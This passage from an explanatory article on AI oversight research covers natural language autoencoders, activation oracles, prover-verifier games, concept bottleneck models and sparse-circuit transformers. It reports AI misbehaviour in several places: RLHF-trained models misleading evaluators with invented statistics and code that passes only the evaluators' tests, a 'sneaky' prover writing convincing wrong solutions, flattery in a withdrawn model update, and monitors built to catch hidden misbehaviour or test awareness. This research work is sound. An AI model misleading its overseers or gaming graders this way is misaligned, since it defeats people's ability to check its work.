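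As a check, the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and signs of suspicion in the NLA's output generally became less common or stayed the same. They also moved Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the signs rose or fell to match. Šekrst and Geld point out that a direction representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would give the same results. The checks therefore show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that Claude believes it is being tested.

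### Confabulation and how to read around it

NLAs frequently confabulate. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. False claims remained about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have several rules for dealing with them:

- Look for themes rather than details. If a text discusses a royal dynasty, the NLA may get the dynasty right and name a king who is not in the text.
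- Give more weight to a claim that recurs across several nearby tokens. True claims recur more often than false ones.
- Check claims about the text against the text itself.
- Confirm anything important with a different method.

The evidence for these sensible rules comes from claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the target's internal reasoning in the same way. Repetition also protects better against random mistakes than systematic ones. If the warm start has trained the verbalizer to report a plan in every poem, it will do so at token after token.

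Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental, because reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then have little effect on the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation.

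Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, though both effects were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that training rewards closeness to the truth, which is enough to explain why an NLA would name the wrong king from the right dynasty.

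After the warm start, an NLA learns from the activation itself, whereas the SmartVault's reporter learned from people's answers. If the predictor represents a fake screen in front of the camera, leaving the screen out of the description should make the activation harder to reconstruct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may therefore report accurately even on a target that would lie when questioned. But omitting a small part of an activation has little effect on the loss, even if that part matters greatly to the diamond's owners.

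Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs can suggest hypotheses, but object that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where people most need them. The auditing game does not resolve this objection, because the researchers planted the motive and knew what to look for. But the Russian replies show that independent evidence is sometimes available.

### Asking questions about an activation

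An *activation oracle* answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the text that produced it is in French. Anthropic describes it as a language model that learns to answer questions about its own activations. Unlike an NLA, it learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. For example, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to identify the subject without seeing the instruction.

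| | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | An activation | An activation and a question |
| Standard for training | Whether the text can rebuild the activation | A known answer |
| Main advantage | Can raise something nobody thought to ask about | Addresses the point of interest directly |
| Main weakness | Training doesn't check whether the text is true | Has to extrapolate to questions without known answers |

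The Russian replies show why unprompted descriptions are useful, since nobody would have thought to ask about the user's native language. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the target represents the user as Russian, it may answer yes because that is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

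Researchers can combine the two methods by training an NLA's verbalizer to answer questions. Oracles trained from a verbalizer did better than those trained from ordinary Claude. But researchers often got similar results with less compute by first training the model to reproduce the text that came just before an activation.

Both methods mainly reveal what information an activation contains, not how the model uses it. Other researchers have trained models to explain other things about a network, such as what a feature in a sparse autoencoder represents or how additional training will change a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose adding a task based on *patching*, in which researchers replace an activation with one from another input and see how the output changes. For instance, they could replace the model's representation of Texas with one of California in the question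 about Dallas and see whether it answers "Sacramento". A model could learn to predict the results of such experiments.

This would partly answer Šekrst and Geld, because the training answers would come from experiments on what an activation does. But the explanations would be narrower. A model could predict that the answer will change to "Sacramento" without being able to produce a useful description of a concept people have never thought to test.

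### Better reconstruction and worse explanations

Bazzani and Mossing measured how useful NLAs are for auditing. Their study is not fully independent, since Mossing is one of the original authors and Bazzani worked through an Anthropic fellowship, but it is the clearest evidence that NLAs can get better at reconstruction without becoming more useful. Scores on all the tests they tracked rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and when a book was written.

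In another test, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had misled it. Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the NLA improved the results. The activations may not contain much information about what Qwen would have answered without the square. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

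The researchers also tried to reduce confabulation by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one text about a Korean language programme mentioned gift cards from Cornell University. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one described it only as probably at a university. When the rewards were applied only in the last 50 rounds, the descriptions became more accurate without becoming much vaguer. However, they were less likely to mention a concept the researchers had deliberately added to the activations.

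NLAs are also hard to use on long transcripts. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal when Qwen had made up a fact, because the signs were spread across the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one token.

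### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour that models do not reveal in their writing and find out why it happens. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

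Translating activations into text is central to the new plan. Lindsey describes it as tractable, unlike a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An NLA can be wrong fairly often and still be worth running as an additional check, as long as people do not relax their other checks when it finds nothing.

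## Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Besides using monitors like Anthropic's to look for what a model leaves out of its writing, developers can train the model to write in a way that is easier to check. The usual way to train on human judgment is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which a reward model trained to imitate people's ratings scores the model's answers. But people approve of some wrong answers, so the model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

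### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

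| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the story model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, they might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. The programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

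Much of this evidence now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model,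 but a developer would be unlikely to withhold it from the model that has to answer the questions.

The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when a grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, as the SmartVault's owners cannot. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

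### A strong prover and a weak verifier

An OpenAI team tried replacing the human rater with a small model that learns to resist being fooled. In a *prover-verifier game*, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a strong model called the prover writes solutions, and a much weaker one called the verifier learns to judge them. The idea comes from *interactive proofs* in theoretical computer science, where, in the words of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), "a powerful prover makes a claim, while a weaker verifier interrogates it". The game aims for two properties:

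- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues use problems with known answers, so software can tell whether a solution's final answer is right. One round goes as follows:

1. **Collect solutions.** The researchers take equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
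2. **Train the verifier.** It learns to score correct solutions to a problem above incorrect ones.
3. **Train the prover.** Software gives it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it rewards incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. **Start again.** Both models return to their original weights, and the new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data. A trick that worked in one round is then less likely to work in the next.

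The reward depends on a, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a is positive, the prover receives a for a solution that fits its role and −a for one that does not. If a is zero or negative, it receives −1. With invented scores, four solutions would earn these rewards:

| Solution | Verifier's score | a | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
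|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but the helpful prover loses a point for it because the verifier rates it as unconvincing. This penalty pushes the prover towards solutions that a weaker model can follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to identify which role wrote a solution by its style, without checking any mathematics.

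In theory, the verifier is complete and sound if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy. But the proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and training real networks is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

### The test on school mathematics

The researchers used large and small models from the GPT-4 family and trained them on primary-school word problems, along with 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had written. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover.

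OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed during training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will catch the first mistake but miss the second.

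The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers to find incorrect solutions that it would accept, and these attackers generally needed more training in later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The smaller verifier in the main experiment remained vulnerable for longer. These tests cover three kinds of attack, so they don't show that the verifier would reject incorrect solutions from every possible prover.

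The size difference between the models also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable, and one resulting solution gave a person's age as "3 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

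The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easy for people to check. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. For comparison, they also judged solutions from a prover trained only to get correct answers. Those solutions had grown longer during training, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than that model did.

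This transfer from small models to people surprised the researchers and is the study's most important result, but it comes from one set of easy problems. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may explain the result.

The sneaky prover is useful for training better checkers. But both provers are the same model given different instructions, so the model that writes clear solutions has also been trained to write convincing wrong ones.

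### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the performance lost when a model is trained to be easier to follow:

legibility tax = accuracy when trained only for correctness − accuracy when trained to be legible

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model in the OpenAI experiment reached 80% accuracy when trained only for correctness and 60% when also trained for legibility, a "legibility tax" of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the legibility training kept half of the improvement that came from training only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

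A similar but weaker tension appears in models that were not trained to be legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and measured how often those models could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh of 12 for helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate and ranked first, so a capable model can still produce reasoning that helps weaker ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning was long and repetitive, which may suit a small model better than a person with 45 seconds to read it.

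### What a checkable solution leaves out

A solution can be easy to check without showing how the model found it. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show how somebody found the two factors. Kirchner and colleagues aim only to help people verify a solution, whatever process produced it, so their solutions may be legible without being faithful to that process. That may be enough for an engineer checking a bridge design, but not for someone looking for a model's hidden motive.

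The game is also a limited check on reasoning, because the software that labels solutions checks only the final answer. One solution shown to contractors included the claim that "the pink frog is a green toad" and still reached the correct total weight of a container of animals. A prover can earn a reward for a faulty argument if it ends in the right number and the verifier gives it a high score.

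The need for known answers is a more serious limit, because without them the software could not determine which solutions to reward in either role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this. The SmartVault's owners would need this kind of transfer, from thefts they understand to thefts they don't.

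Some knowledge may also be impossible to write out as a solution. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot justify in words. Concepts that only machines have could cause the same problem. If a solution depends on an idea that the verifier cannot follow, the reward steers the prover towards a more familiar argument, and part of the tax on harder problems might come from giving up such ideas. Nobody has measured this, and it is unlikely to explain much of the tax on school mathematics.

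### Separating solving from explaining

The OpenAI experiment may have exaggerated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clear solutions, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it to the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the result into a clear solution.

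Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a *solver* only for correct answers, then froze it. A *translator* learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could judge them, while a sneaky translator learned to argue for wrong answers. On 1,024 new school problems, the models had these results:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
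| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, partly because the translator has to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee noted that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to judge. They suggest that the prover in the ordinary game may lose accuracy because it has no room to reason before writing a solution, as well as because it has two jobs. Their version of that game scored far below OpenAI's, but it also started from a much weaker model.

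Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a much lower standard than showing how the solver reached it. The translator may replace the solver's method with one that is easier to explain. Separating solving from translating therefore lowers the legibility tax by making readers less likely to see the reasoning that produced the answer.

Another difficulty arises when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator must then present a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are in effect trying to trick the verifier. In training, they never give a positive reward for translating a wrong answer. But on a new problem, the translator has no answer key and may not detect that the solver's answer is wrong.

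Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, go further and give the explaining model the correct solution from the start. Their teacher only has to connect the question to the solution, and its reward comes from a student model:

reward = how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation − λ × how unexpected the student finds the steps

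With the first part alone, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution. The second part discourages this, because a student that has seen only the question would assign a low probability to the answer appearing without reasoning that leads to it. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. Both also give extra weight to the worst single token, so a single step the student can't follow lowers the score even in a long explanation.

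The teacher had 7 billion weights. Students of the same size trained on its explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 46.6% for students trained on edited reasoning from much larger models. So a model can explain solutions well without being strong at solving problems. But Cetin and colleagues tested model students rather than people, and their teacher is never trained to reject a bad solution. The same reward would favour a smooth explanation of a wrong solution if the teacher were given one.

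### Proofs with no answer to look up

Proofs can't be graded by matching final answers, because the argument itself is the answer. Models also rarely admit that they have failed to find a proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), researchers analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which even the strongest model "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time.

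Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, replaced the answer key with expert judgment. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained another checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real. By that checker's own ratings, the quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

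They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof would get nothing if it called the proof perfect, but could still get the 24% if it described the flaws accurately. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checking replaced the mathematicians entirely. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

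Like the game, this work uses a trained checker, but for much harder mathematics and without a weak verifier. By the end, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. Shao and colleagues measured whether the proofs were correct, not how easily people could follow them. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing proofs of open problems and reports that a checker built on the same model as the prover often missed subtle flaws, even when the two ran separately.

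One remedy is to check each proof many times. The system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all eight would miss it only once in 256 times. But repeating the check doesn't help with the kinds of flaws that every check misses.

A prover cannot persuade a fixed checking program, such as the one in Lean. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes work by Amit and colleagues in which a model learns to convince a hand-written verifier. The verifier checks each answer as the model produces it, and must reject wrong answers from any prover. People can write such a verifier only where they already know exactly what a valid argument looks like.

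## Building models out of readable parts

People may be able to check a model's solution without seeing how the model found it. Some researchers therefore constrain the model's calculation instead of its text, so that the model can reach its answer only through parts that people can read. They either make the model work through a list of named concepts or remove so many of its connections that a person can trace the rest.

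### The concept bottleneck

A *concept bottleneck model* scores an image or text on a list of named concepts, then chooses an answer from those scores alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes the concepts as "ideally human-understandable".

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a barn swallow or a tree swallow. It scores three concepts from 0 to 1. A final layer multiplies each score by a weight for each species and adds up the results. With invented numbers:

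| Concept | Score | Weight for barn swallow | Weight for tree swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue back | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Red throat | 0.1 | 3 | −1 |
| Long forked tail | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.0 for the barn swallow and 2.7 − 0.1 + 0 = 2.6 for the tree swallow, so the model outputs "tree swallow". A birdwatcher sees in the photograph that the throat is red but in shadow, and changes that score from 0.1 to 1. The totals become 4.7 for the barn swallow and 1.7 for the tree swallow, so the output changes to "barn swallow". She has corrected the output without retraining the model, and she knows which mistake caused the error.

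Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though a few systems had used the idea for particular tasks since 2009. They tested it on identifying birds and on grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and became substantially more accurate when the researchers corrected mistaken concept scores. Such corrections only work if the model's answer depends on the scores. In some earlier designs, the network predicted concepts alongside its answer, so correcting a concept didn't change the answer.

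### Missing concepts and leaking scores

Somebody has to supply the list of concepts. The bird experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, according to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Most tasks have no such list. Researchers have asked language models to write one, but De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that the suggestions for skin photographs included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". A list may also omit something the task depends on, which makes the model less accurate.

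The other standing problem is *information leakage*, where a score carries information not covered by its name. The "red throat" score might rise slightly whenever there is water in the background, and the final layer could learn to use this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. An explanation could correctly report how much the "sports" score affected the answer and still mislead people about what the score measured.

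Leakage can make the concepts' names irrelevant. Suppose a network's activation is (3, 1), and the model has two concept scores, one equal to the sum of those numbers (4) and one equal to their difference (2). The final layer can recover the 3 by halving the sum of the scores, and the 1 by halving their difference. It can then do anything an ordinary network could do with the same activation, and would be just as accurate if the researchers had given the scores unrelated names. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which random words worked about as well as real concepts. Researchers try to limit leakage by restricting how many concepts each decision can use. In this example, if the final layer could use only one of the two scores, it could no longer recover both numbers.

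That restriction fails if the labels reveal the answer. One earlier method labelled each concept only in photographs of the species it was meant to describe, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the method nearly matched an ordinary model while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction.

### Taking the list from the model itself

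De Santis, a student in Milan who did the work while visiting MIT, and his co-authors take their concepts from an ordinary image classifier that has already learned the task. Their method has four stages:

1. **Find.** A sparse autoencoder, the tool Goodfire used on its DNA model, breaks the classifier's activations into features.
2. **Name.** GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that do not, and writes a short name for the difference. It may not use the name of a category, such as a bird species.
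3. **Label.** GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. **Train.** A new layer learns to predict those labels from the classifier's activations, and a final layer learns to choose the answer from the new layer's scores.

The researchers do not use the features themselves as scores, because a feature's name is only a guess about what it responds to. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in their largest test.

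To keep explanations short, they measure the *number of contributing concepts*. A concept's contribution to a decision is its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring any minus sign. The measure counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the three largest add up to 9.6, so the number is 3. The main comparison held every concept bottleneck model to an average of five:

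| Task | Ordinary model | New method | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion (ISIC 2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 general categories (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The limit of five concepts is an average across predictions, although MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes it as a limit for each one. The other concepts can still supply up to 5% of the total. All the bottleneck models had the same limit, so the new method's advantage is that it loses less accuracy when its explanations have to be short. It still scores three to seven points below an ordinary model. Some of its lead may come from better labels, because one rival method relied on an object detector that De Santis and colleagues suspect is worse than GPT-4.1 at medical images.

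The explanations are clearer mainly because they name things that people can look for. The model misclassified one harmless skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after giving a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that score to zero, the model gave the right answer. A dermatologist could look for those nests in the image and make the same correction.

Leakage persists, however. On the bird photographs, real concepts beat random words when each decision used three to five concepts, but random words did about as well when each decision used ten or more. The layer that produces the scores is also as opaque as any other network, so nobody can see whether the "red throat" score depends on the throat or on something that usually accompanies it. The SmartVault's owners would have the same problem with a score named "diamond present", which might work like the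 human simulator.

### Circuits small enough to draw

A concept score does not show how the network calculated it. To make such calculations easier to follow, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models, with nearly all weights set to zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. After each training step, the software kept the largest weights in each part of the network and reset the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

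In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can draw on every number in the running list for a token, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons. This spreading is difficult when each neuron has only a few connections, so the model tends to represent a simple concept with one neuron or a handful.

The models learned to continue computer code written in Python. In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The *circuit* for this task, meaning the part of the network that performs it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows:

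1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. Where the quoted text should end, a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.
3. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

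Gao and colleagues measured circuit size on 20 tasks like this one, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node was fixed at its average value. They then counted the connections among the remaining nodes and took the geometric mean across tasks, so that one huge circuit would not dominate the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. By this measure, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

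Understanding a second circuit let researchers predict when a model would fail. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Kim and colleagues proposed predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs as the test of whether a person understands it. Ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had made readable, made the same mistake, so the understanding carried over to them.

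A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network can improve both. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a post announcing the work, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that it was unlikely anyone would ever train the most advanced models this way.

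Removing weights from an ordinary model after training would take less compute, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this did not simplify the computation in an image model. Gao and colleagues instead tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

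A circuit can also be easy to read without being faithful to what the model computes. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits differ from the models' actual computations. The search finds a part of the network that can do the task alone, but a different part may do it when the whole network is running. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons in a model that completes children's stories. Fourteen of them closely reproduced the model's prediction, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the model seems to have had another way to predict the same word.

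OpenAI ran a similar check and found that deleting its circuits severely harmed performance, so the circuits matter to the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the surviving weights one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models. There is therefore better evidence that sparse models are easier to read than that any particular circuit diagram is complete.

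### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs has taken the concept bottleneck much further than OpenAI has taken sparse weights. In February 2026 the company released a language model with 8 billion weights, much larger than earlier language models with interpretable parts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls it the first language model that can trace any token it produces to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

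Just before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The design builds in the linear structure described by the linear representation hypothesis instead of relying on training to produce it. It has three parts: 33,732 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model forms itself, and a remainder containing whatever neither set captures. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

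Madsen and colleagues generated their list of concepts automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages of text, producing 14 million different tags, and software grouped similar tags and merged duplicates. The researchers then showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. People also rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written each name. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

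Steerling does not match most of the ordinary models that Madsen and colleagues compared it with:

| Model | Average on 7 tests, before instruction training | Average on 6 tests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling, which explains part of the gap. They also date from 2023 to 2025, so Steerling is far behind the best models of late 2026.

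Madsen and colleagues argue that the legibility tax does not grow with model size. They trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept parts, and found what they describe as a small, fixed penalty. If this holds for the largest models, building concepts into them could be practical. But the same list of concepts takes up about 89% of the weights in a very small model and 4% in Steerling, so the handicap is greatest in the smallest models and shrinks with size. A much more capable model may also need a much longer list. Steerling itself is compared with other organisations' models, which were trained on different data.

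It is also unclear how much of Steerling people can read. The concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each token before instruction training, and 89% after it. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones contribute. The researchers tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but the model lost so much ability that they kept it. A measure of the overlap between the named and unnamed parts nearly doubled during instruction training, which makes it harder to tell what each contributes.

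The concepts can also serve as controls, since a user can strengthen one to bring a subject into the text. In an early version, strengthening concepts damaged the writing, and about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. The controls scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of subject and writing quality, compared with 1.16 for naming and describing the concept in the prompt. Further training that taught the model to respond to the controls raised their score to 1.15, about the same as prompting.

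### Whether readable models must use human concepts

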